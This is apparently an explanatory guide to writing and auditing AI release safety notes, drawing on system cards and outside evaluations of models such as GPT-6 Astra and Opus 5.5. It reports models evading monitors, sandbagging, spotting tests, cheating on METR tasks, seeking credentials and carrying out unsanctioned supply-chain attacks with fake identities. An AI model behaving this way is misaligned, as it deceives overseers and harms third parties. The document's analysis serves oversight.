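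Readers trust a note partly because it includes results that the company would rather not have. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated as coding agents. Its website lists refusal rates of 81.0% for Opus 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1, in a test with 61 harmful requests and ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

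Another unfavourable result is harder to find. Anthropic tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's reasoning. The summary for Haiku 5.5, released in October, adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test when its reasoning was hidden. Anthropic emphasises the first result because its monitors read the reasoning in practice. But the second result shows how much the monitor relies on seeing the reasoning, so the two should appear together.

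OpenAI's seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this protection has weakened, with Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

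OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, and it reports that the model breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. This disclosure is useful because it names the problem and the conditions in which it appeared. But the overview doesn't give rates, so "can sometimes evade" could mean one attempt in a hundred or one in three.

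One favourable result in the overview is also less clear than it looks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied on the model's reasoning, some of the fall could come from Astra revealing less. The writer could have addressed this by explaining what information the flagging system had access to.

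Other developers emphasise different subjects. Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI's late-2025 note for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks, dual-use risks and openness about data and training, while Google's note for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, the model's design, sustainability and safety tests. They also scored the documentation of 50 models. Among the safety subjects, developers lost the most points on deception. xAI and Anthropic both scored about 80%. The scores, which three language models assigned, measure how fully a developer covers a subject rather than the quality of its tests, so two notes with similar scores aren't necessarily equally informative.

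### Safeguards and outside tests

For each safeguard, the writer should give the attack it is meant to stop, how often it failed, and how often it blocked harmless requests. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 follow the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The company has temporarily chosen a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. Customers can learn from this why the model may refuse legitimate work and that the company considers the setting temporary. But the comparison with Fable 5.1 helps only readers who know how robust that model's safeguards are.

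OpenAI's overview has the same weakness. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol, which doesn't show how robust Astra is. A safeguard whose failure rate fell from 50% to 25% would be significantly more robust, but few people would rely on it.

Reporting counts solves much of this problem. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against the model while it operated a computer, compared with five successes against Opus 5. It calls the two results comparable because the difference could be noise. The attacker's success rate stayed the same when Anthropic switched on its additional safeguards. The model already resisted these attacks so well that the test could hardly have shown a benefit, but Anthropic was right to include the result.

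A release safety note needs to describe the terms of outside testing in as much detail as the findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) reports that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days, and ran five tasks in that time. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

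METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It also stated that it didn't try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were "consistent" with its own judgement on AI research. This is fair support for the estimate of pace, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an outside ruling that the model is below the threshold.

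### From remaining risk to revision

Next, the writer explains what could still go wrong with the safeguards in place, how likely that is, and what the estimate depends on. For example, Anthropic judges the risk that Opus 5.5 will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment to be "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described this risk as "very low" for Fable 5. Anthropic raised the estimate in August because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

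Anthropic's explanation of the change helps, since readers could otherwise assume that the new model was more dangerous. But "low" and "very low" are useful only if readers know the difference between them. A developer that can't defend a number can still describe the chain of events it is worried about, name the safeguard that should stop it, and state what evidence would make it raise its risk estimate again.

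The note should then record the release decision, including the person or body that approved it, the date, the main reasons and any serious disagreement. OpenAI's overview for Astra opens with "Today, we are releasing GPT‑6 Astra" and then describes improvements and protections. It doesn't identify who approved the release or explain why OpenAI found the remaining risk acceptable. A list of improvements can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a model may be safer than its predecessor and still not safe enough.

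Known gaps deserve their own part because authors tend to scatter them or reduce them to a phrase. Anthropic writes in its launch announcement that it has broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". A safety team would need something more specific to act on, such as a list of the languages, tools and task lengths that nobody tested.

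Finally, the note needs a dated record of changes and a statement of what would lead to another change. OpenAI (2026) records in the change log for Astra's system card that on 22 September it corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation and noted that it had updated some alignment tests. It also added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another appendix, on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

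A small edit to a note can change a commitment. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mostly records corrected scores and wording, but one entry records a change to a commitment, from "all future models" above a certain level of ability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explains that the new wording matches its original commitment. The log lets readers compare the two versions and judge the change for themselves, which they couldn't do if the company had replaced the file without comment.

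These logs record past corrections. The writer should also name events that would trigger an update, such as a new way around a safeguard, a serious incident, access for a new group of users, or a better testing method that reveals more of the model's abilities. Outsiders can then tell when an update is overdue.

### From a test result to a paragraph

Suppose the developer's test log for the flaw-finding model contains the line "11 June version, no refusals, six-hour limit, 18/120". A hurried writer might turn this into "The model showed moderate cyber ability, and we have strong safeguards in place."

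To do better, the writer starts with the threshold. The company's invented framework counts it as reached if the model, working alone, can find and exploit an unknown flaw in at least 20% of well-maintained programs. The model succeeded with 18 of 120 programs, or 15%, which looks like a pass. But with so few programs, the result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 10% to 22%. The range includes 20%, and a patient attacker could work for longer than six hours. The company therefore can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and the writer has to explain what it did about that. The finished paragraph could read:

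> We tested the version of 11 June, without refusal training or classifiers, on 120 well-maintained open-source programs, with one six-hour attempt at each. Working alone, it found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in 18 of them (15%; 95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Our threshold is 20%. We treat it as reached because the interval includes 20% and longer attempts might succeed more often. In the public version, a classifier blocks flaw-finding. Our testers got past it in 3 of 500 attempts, all with one method, which we have since blocked, but a skilled attacker may find another. On 2 July the chief executive approved the public release with the classifier, and the full version for forty vetted security firms. We will withdraw the full version if monitoring shows a customer attacking systems it does not own. We did not test industrial software.

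The developer can leave out the method that defeated the classifier, and can withhold the names of the 18 programs until their maintainers have repaired the flaws. Readers can follow the reasoning without these details.

### When anyone can download the model

If the same developer published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), much of the second half of the paragraph would no longer hold. People could run the model without the classifier and could remove its refusals through further training. The developer couldn't restrict the full version to forty firms or withdraw copies that others had downloaded. The writer would have to judge the remaining risk as if a determined user had removed every safeguard, and report how much work removing them takes.

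Existing documents rarely help with this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety and 106 had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others. In the safety sections, developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested or when the protections failed.

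The paper includes a template for a safety card. The template's first large section covers the model's heritage, including which model it was developed from and which others supplied training data, examples to imitate or feedback. A model can acquire another model's refusal patterns and blind spots without sharing its weights. The developer then describes how it trained the model to behave safely and whether people or other AI systems gave the feedback.

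The behaviour part of the template describes specific situations instead of giving general warnings. Examples include a direct harmful request, a request framed as role-play, and one that escalates over several turns. A sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". The developer also states the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers.

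The section on bypassing safeguards is the most important addition. In it, the developer states whether it has confirmed by testing that further training can remove the safeguards, how much effort this took, and which method worked best. Naming the general type of method is enough to warn users, and full instructions would mainly help people who want to remove the safeguards.

The last part of the card is a notice for people who modify the model. Chae and colleagues want it to state that the card's safety findings apply only to this release, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. The card also includes a version number, the date of the last update and, if one is scheduled, the date of the next review. These make it easier to notice when a changed model still has its old card.

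The template makes numerical safety benchmarks optional, on the grounds that a model's origins are more informative. That may suit a small developer adapting someone else's model, but a frontier developer's readers need to know how often a dangerous test succeeded. The template also has no fields for capability thresholds, residual risk or the release decision. A frontier developer that publishes weights should therefore keep the eleven parts above and add the template's sections on heritage, bypassing and modified versions.

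## Checking a release safety note

Few readers of a release safety note can repeat the developer's tests, but they can check whether the note supports its own conclusions. For this they need the note, the developer's safety framework and the release announcement. A reader can take these steps:

1. Compare the note's date with the day the first customers got access, and save a copy in case the developer edits it.
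2. Find out which version of the model each tester used, and what the developer changed before release.
3. For each result, find out whether the safeguards were on or off.
4. Trace each conclusion to a stated result, and ask what else could explain that result.
5. List what the framework requires at every threshold the model has reached, then look for each item in the note.

The last step works best when it starts from the framework, because someone who reads only the note cannot tell what it leaves out.

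### The checks applied to a real note

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful for practice because it is long and fairly candid. OpenAI published it on 3 September, the day it released the model, so the card was on time. Six days later, it added caveats to the alignment section, including that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. People who read the card on release day saw a more confident version. OpenAI describes these edits in the change log, but only a saved copy would show the old text.

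The testers did not all use the released version. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative" one, a description that doesn't specify what OpenAI changed afterwards. If the company only added safeguards, Apollo's results probably still apply to the underlying model, but further training could have altered its behaviour. The versions of older models used in a comparison also need checking. OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it first released, and that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones. A chart that combines numbers from successive cards could therefore show a trend that doesn't exist.

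Safeguards can change a comparison a lot. OpenAI tested how often its models caused harm, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in simulated workplaces. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The improvement was therefore more than fivefold without the instructions but less than threefold with them. Both comparisons are worth reporting, because the rates without instructions show what might happen if the instructions failed, while the rates with them are closer to what customers experience.

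Other test conditions can matter just as much. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two Astra models had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions made the attack easier. AISI also noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The test therefore neither shows that the models could break into any well-protected company nor sets an upper limit on their ability.

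The next step is to check whether a conclusion follows from its result. OpenAI bases its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol partly on a simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In the full card, OpenAI explains that it judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, where Astra reveals less than Sol. Astra's lower count is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than it appears. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

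To compare a note with the safety framework, the reader needs to know whether the developer judged that the model reached each threshold. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at High for AI self-improvement. A reader would look up what the framework requires at each of these levels and search the card for evidence that OpenAI had done it.

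The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, made this kind of objection after the first Astra release, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an allegation, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody did the work. But such an omission gives outsiders a specific question to ask the company, though it may be harder to act on than a false statement, for which the law sets penalties.

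### What surveys have found

Surveys show which subjects developers tend to leave out. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, sorted the contents of 100 model cards from Hugging Face into eleven categories and rated each category in each card as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's outputs.

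The gap is larger than these figures show, because cards often mentioned safety without giving details. However, most developers on Hugging Face are not frontier developers, and a small translation model may not need much safety testing. The paper also slightly overstates its case when it describes several important categories as falling below 50%, because only interpretability does among the categories with figures in the text.

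The paper's separate scoring of 50 models gives more weight to safety than to technical detail. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were each worth up to four points per model, or 200 points per topic across all the models. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

A safety note may omit child safety test results for legal reasons. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that US law prohibits people from deliberately generating child sexual abuse material, even to test a safeguard. Developers therefore report either testing related but legal concepts or not testing at all. A note can still state which the developer did, so that readers don't have to guess.

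A newer count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases. Only nine models, about 1% of all releases, had a result available by launch. General claims that a company had tested a model for safety didn't count.

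The companies may have tested more models privately, and the total includes releases that were never at the frontier. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require developers to publish such tests. The firm gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count doesn't show how the two countries compare.

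The main difficulty with the notes that developers do publish is comparing them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, turned the documents of frontier models into trading cards to make their differences easier to see. They found that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. On several well-known benchmarks, scores are so close to the top that small differences mean little. Readers can use the cards, on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, to look for gaps in each company's reporting, but a gap only shows that the company didn't report something.

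### One set of runs, three headline numbers

Even a clearly stated number in the note may depend on how the test was scored. METR often reports a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

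In some runs, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task didn't allow. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
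| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same under all three rules. A model that cheats may still have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

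METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may be right, but the time horizon does little to support it. A developer that quoted only "11.3 hours" in its note would report a real result but hide most of the uncertainty.

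The problem extends beyond this model. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Readers should therefore check how a note treats cheating and whether another reasonable rule would have moved the result across a threshold.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times and the model never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

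p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. A model that fails once in a hundred uses would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. Over 1,000 uses, that model would almost certainly fail at least once, since its chance of avoiding failure is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The developer could still truthfully report that it saw no failures in testing. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a note reports a 0% failure rate without the number of trials, the reader can't calculate the bound, which would be about 14% for only 20 trials.

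A large number of trials does not help much if real use differs from the test. Apollo put Astra in a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.015% on the rate. Without that explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. The 0.015% bound applies only to prompts like those that explained the harm, and ordinary users rarely include such an explanation.

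The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which can be false in real use. Thousands of copies of a model may share the same faulty tool or misleading instruction and fail together. A user who finds a way around a safeguard can repeat it and tell others. Attackers also choose the requests most likely to work and keep trying. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid harmful instructions in material that the model read. OpenAI reports that, given 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases.

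Rare failures can share a cause, as happened at Anthropic. The company reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. That is about one in 47,000 runs, so a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic traced the incidents to a misconfigured environment, which had live internet access although the models had been told they were in a simulation. The risk in an environment with the same fault could therefore be much higher than the average across all runs. A developer would learn more by looking for such faults than by repeating a test in a correctly configured environment.

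### When the model recognises the test

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, more trials won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Because of these rates and the short, three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

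OpenAI tried to check whether test recognition could explain Astra's better results in the coding simulation. It excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it only catches awareness that a model writes down. The problem also seems to be growing, as thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

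METR had made a related argument about Sol in June. It found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra did misbehave much less in OpenAI's tests. This could mean that OpenAI's training worked or that Astra had learned to avoid detection, and a test that looks only at visible misbehaviour can't distinguish between the two.

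### Comparing Astra's note with a later outside test

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI published the Astra card, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises software to reach the people who use it. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

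AISI tested Astra before its public release by giving it difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The internet was simulated, so the model could not reach any real systems. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off. The rates from these tests therefore don't estimate how often a customer's copy of Astra would attack someone.

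The results also depend on how the test handled requests for permission. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In real use, a person might well refuse, which would stop some of the attacks if the model obeyed. Part of the difference between the models could also come from skill, since a less capable model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it.

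AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often suspected that its environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. But there is evidence that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation. While comparing two test networks in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Because Mythos 5 is a different company's model, the incident makes AISI's concern about Astra more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

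OpenAI had disclosed the behaviour in its card on release day. In the section on outside evaluations, it reported that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when AISI's instructions prohibited access more explicitly. OpenAI also described the fake identities Astra had created and the doubts about whether Astra knew it was in a simulation. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the 12% and 29.2% figures may not be comparable. The increase doesn't show that the model became more dangerous during September.

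However, the disclosure was easy to miss. OpenAI did not mention the AISI result in the seven-point overview at the front of the card, where it described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI also left it out of the launch announcement. Socket sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such attacks, but readers can check the announcement themselves.

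The card also gave no rate for Sol in AISI's test. This mattered because OpenAI's own test of a similar question had produced the opposite ranking. When OpenAI placed two forbidden targets near very difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked them in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's comparison later showed why the warning was needed. Astra can behave better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's, but the overview mentioned only the OpenAI results. If OpenAI already had Sol's rate in the AISI test, it should have included it there. If it didn't, it could at least have written that an outside evaluator had found serious violations and that OpenAI did not yet know whether Sol behaved better.

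## How a developer attaches conditions to a release

When developers report a worrying result in a release safety note, they often attach a deployment condition, such as a limit on who gets the model or a duty to monitor how it is used. This section covers conditions that developers set themselves. Governments also impose some, as with the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6.

### From a finding to a condition

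The developer starts with the finding and identifies how it could lead to harm. It then chooses a condition meant to prevent this, makes one person responsible for it, and tests whether it works. Finally, the developer writes down what would lead it to tighten, lift or end the condition.

Naming the route matters because one finding can lead to harm in several ways. With the invented model that finds unknown software flaws, a criminal could pose as a security firm, an honest firm could lose its password, a thief could steal the model's weights, or the model could attack systems outside its task. Vetting customers helps against the criminal but not against the model's own behaviour.

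OpenAI uses a similar order in its Preparedness Framework. Staff identify the plausible ways a planned release could cause severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure the safeguards and what result is good enough. They record all this, along with the residual risk, in a Safeguards Report. If the company's Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose other deployment conditions. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. However, the framework doesn't require an owner for each safeguard or a trigger written in advance.

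For the invented model, a complete record of one condition could read:

> The model found and exploited unknown flaws in 18 of 120 programs. A criminal could use this ability to attack software before the maintainers can repair it. We therefore allow only forty vetted security firms to use this function, and only on systems they own or have written permission to test. The head of security is responsible for this condition and can suspend a customer without asking the sales team. Every month, testers try to get in by posing as a rejected applicant and as a thief with a customer's password. If either attempt succeeds, we admit no new firms until we have fixed the cause. We may admit more firms after six months without a successful test attack. We will withdraw the full version if monitoring shows a customer attacking systems it does not own.

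The condition stays in place until there is evidence for lifting it. With a six-month expiry date, the condition could end before the developer had learned anything about the risk.

### Types of condition and how they fail

The examples in this table are also invented.

| Type | Example | Enforcement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Only vetted firms get access | Identity checks and contracts | A customer shares its password, or a banned user opens a new account |
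| **Functions** | The public version can't search for flaws | Refusal training, classifiers or a separate model version | A user finds a jailbreak or splits the task into harmless-looking parts |
| **Place of use** | Customers run the model only in a closed test network | Network controls and contracts | Someone misconfigures the network |
| **Time or scale** | Each firm gets 1,000 requests a day for three months | Quotas and expiry dates on accounts | A user spreads requests over many accounts |
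| **Monitoring** | Staff review every flagged session within an hour | Automated monitors and staff on call | False alarms overwhelm the staff |
| **Withdrawal** | A customer that attacks an outside system loses access | A stop mechanism and a person authorised to use it | Staff argue about whether the trigger applies |

Contracts can cover things the developer can't see, such as whether a customer had permission to test a system. But they mostly work after a breach has happened, and only against customers with something to lose. A criminal with a false identity won't worry much about breaching a contract, so the developer also needs to check accounts. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring these checks by how many accounts testers can create without being detected.

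A developer can also vary the conditions between accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve good or harmful ends when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Most customers avoid the stricter treatment, but the approach depends on OpenAI flagging the right accounts.

A separate model version offers the strongest protection if the public version lacks the dangerous ability. Often, though, the two versions are the same model with different safeguards, so the public version still has the ability and a jailbreak may bring it out.

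Even a strong safeguard fails if the developer doesn't apply it where the harm occurs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered all training and inference with tools. A condition should therefore list the settings it covers, including the developer's own tests.

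Withdrawal triggers need a default for when staff are unsure. Under rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a good default because anyone who wants to continue has to justify it.

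In November, OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the August timings still apply, up to an hour could pass before anyone gives that order, and an agent can take many steps in that time.

A developer can also restore access in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

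### Why a classifier may need a smaller audience

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even an accurate classifier produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the invented model receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That is 100 harmful requests. A classifier that catches 95% of them finds 95 and misses five. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, it produces about 10,000 false flags:

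95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is therefore correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. The developer could instead block every flagged request automatically, but it would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests a day and would not know which 95 users to investigate.

Now suppose the developer restricts the risky function to vetted users, who make 50,000 requests a day. At the same error rate, the classifier produces about 50 false flags a day, which one person can review in just over four hours. The share of flags that are correct does not improve unless vetting changes the share of requests that are harmful. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, these users make one harmful request every two days. The restriction helps because there are few enough flags for people to review them all.

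The calculation is optimistic about false flags, because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. The classifier might wrongly flag 2% of vetted users' requests instead of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false flags a day and require about ten reviewers. Attackers would also have a reason to target vetted accounts, and one stolen account could send many harmful requests in an afternoon. The developer should therefore measure the error rate on vetted users' actual work before deciding how many to admit.

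Adding a second, more thorough check can also reduce the load. In its internal monitoring, OpenAI runs low-compute detectors on every token the model generates and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. If a second stage in the invented example cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the real ones, people would have about 100 false and 90 real flags to review. That accuracy would be hard to achieve, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are those that most resemble harmful ones.

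### Conditions on downloadable weights

All of these methods require the developer to control an account, a server or a network connection. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control and can't recall the copies. It can still attach a licence that prohibits using the model for attacks, but it can't see who breaks the licence or block them. If someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can update the classifier for every user at once. With downloaded weights, users have to install the update themselves, and an attacker has no reason to install it.

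For this reason, only measures taken before publication can last, and even these may weaken. OpenAI's framework mentions filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data or removing it from the trained model, but a skilled user might train it back in. Meta therefore assumes in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that attackers can retrain an openly released model. Before such a release, Meta itself tries to train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could achieve.

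A developer can also start with hosted access and publish the weights later, once it has seen how people misuse the model. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so it calls for stronger evidence than hosted access does. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept less security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks, but gives no measure for comparing them.

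### What four companies require before release

The table sets out the main rules in the companies' frameworks. Google's and Meta's date from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025.

| Company | Required before release | When it forbids release or further work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Safeguards for the thresholds the model has reached | No unconditional duty to pause | The company; its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
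| **Google** | A finding that the residual risk is acceptable, with a written safety case at the higher thresholds | External release: until the risk is acceptable | The "appropriate governance function" |
| **Meta** | At "high" or "critical" risk, tested safeguards that reduce it to "moderate or lower" | Release: until the safeguards achieve this. Development at "critical": unless catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
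| **OpenAI** | At High or Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Development at Critical: until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Company leadership; the board can reverse the decision |

OpenAI, Google and Meta forbid the release of a dangerous model only until they judge their own safeguards adequate. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could do considerable harm without triggering its rules. Google writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It may also skip its full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

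Meta publishes numerical requirements that outsiders could check and criticize. For example, it requires a model above "moderate" risk to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test on information that could support biological weapons. The minimum is 40% under a typical set of jailbreaks, so a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the attacked prompts and still pass. Meta also requires other evidence and may raise the figures, but 40% is a low minimum for a weapons safeguard.

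Meta's cybersecurity rule is more cautious. If a model can solve at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and does not release it until harder tests are complete.

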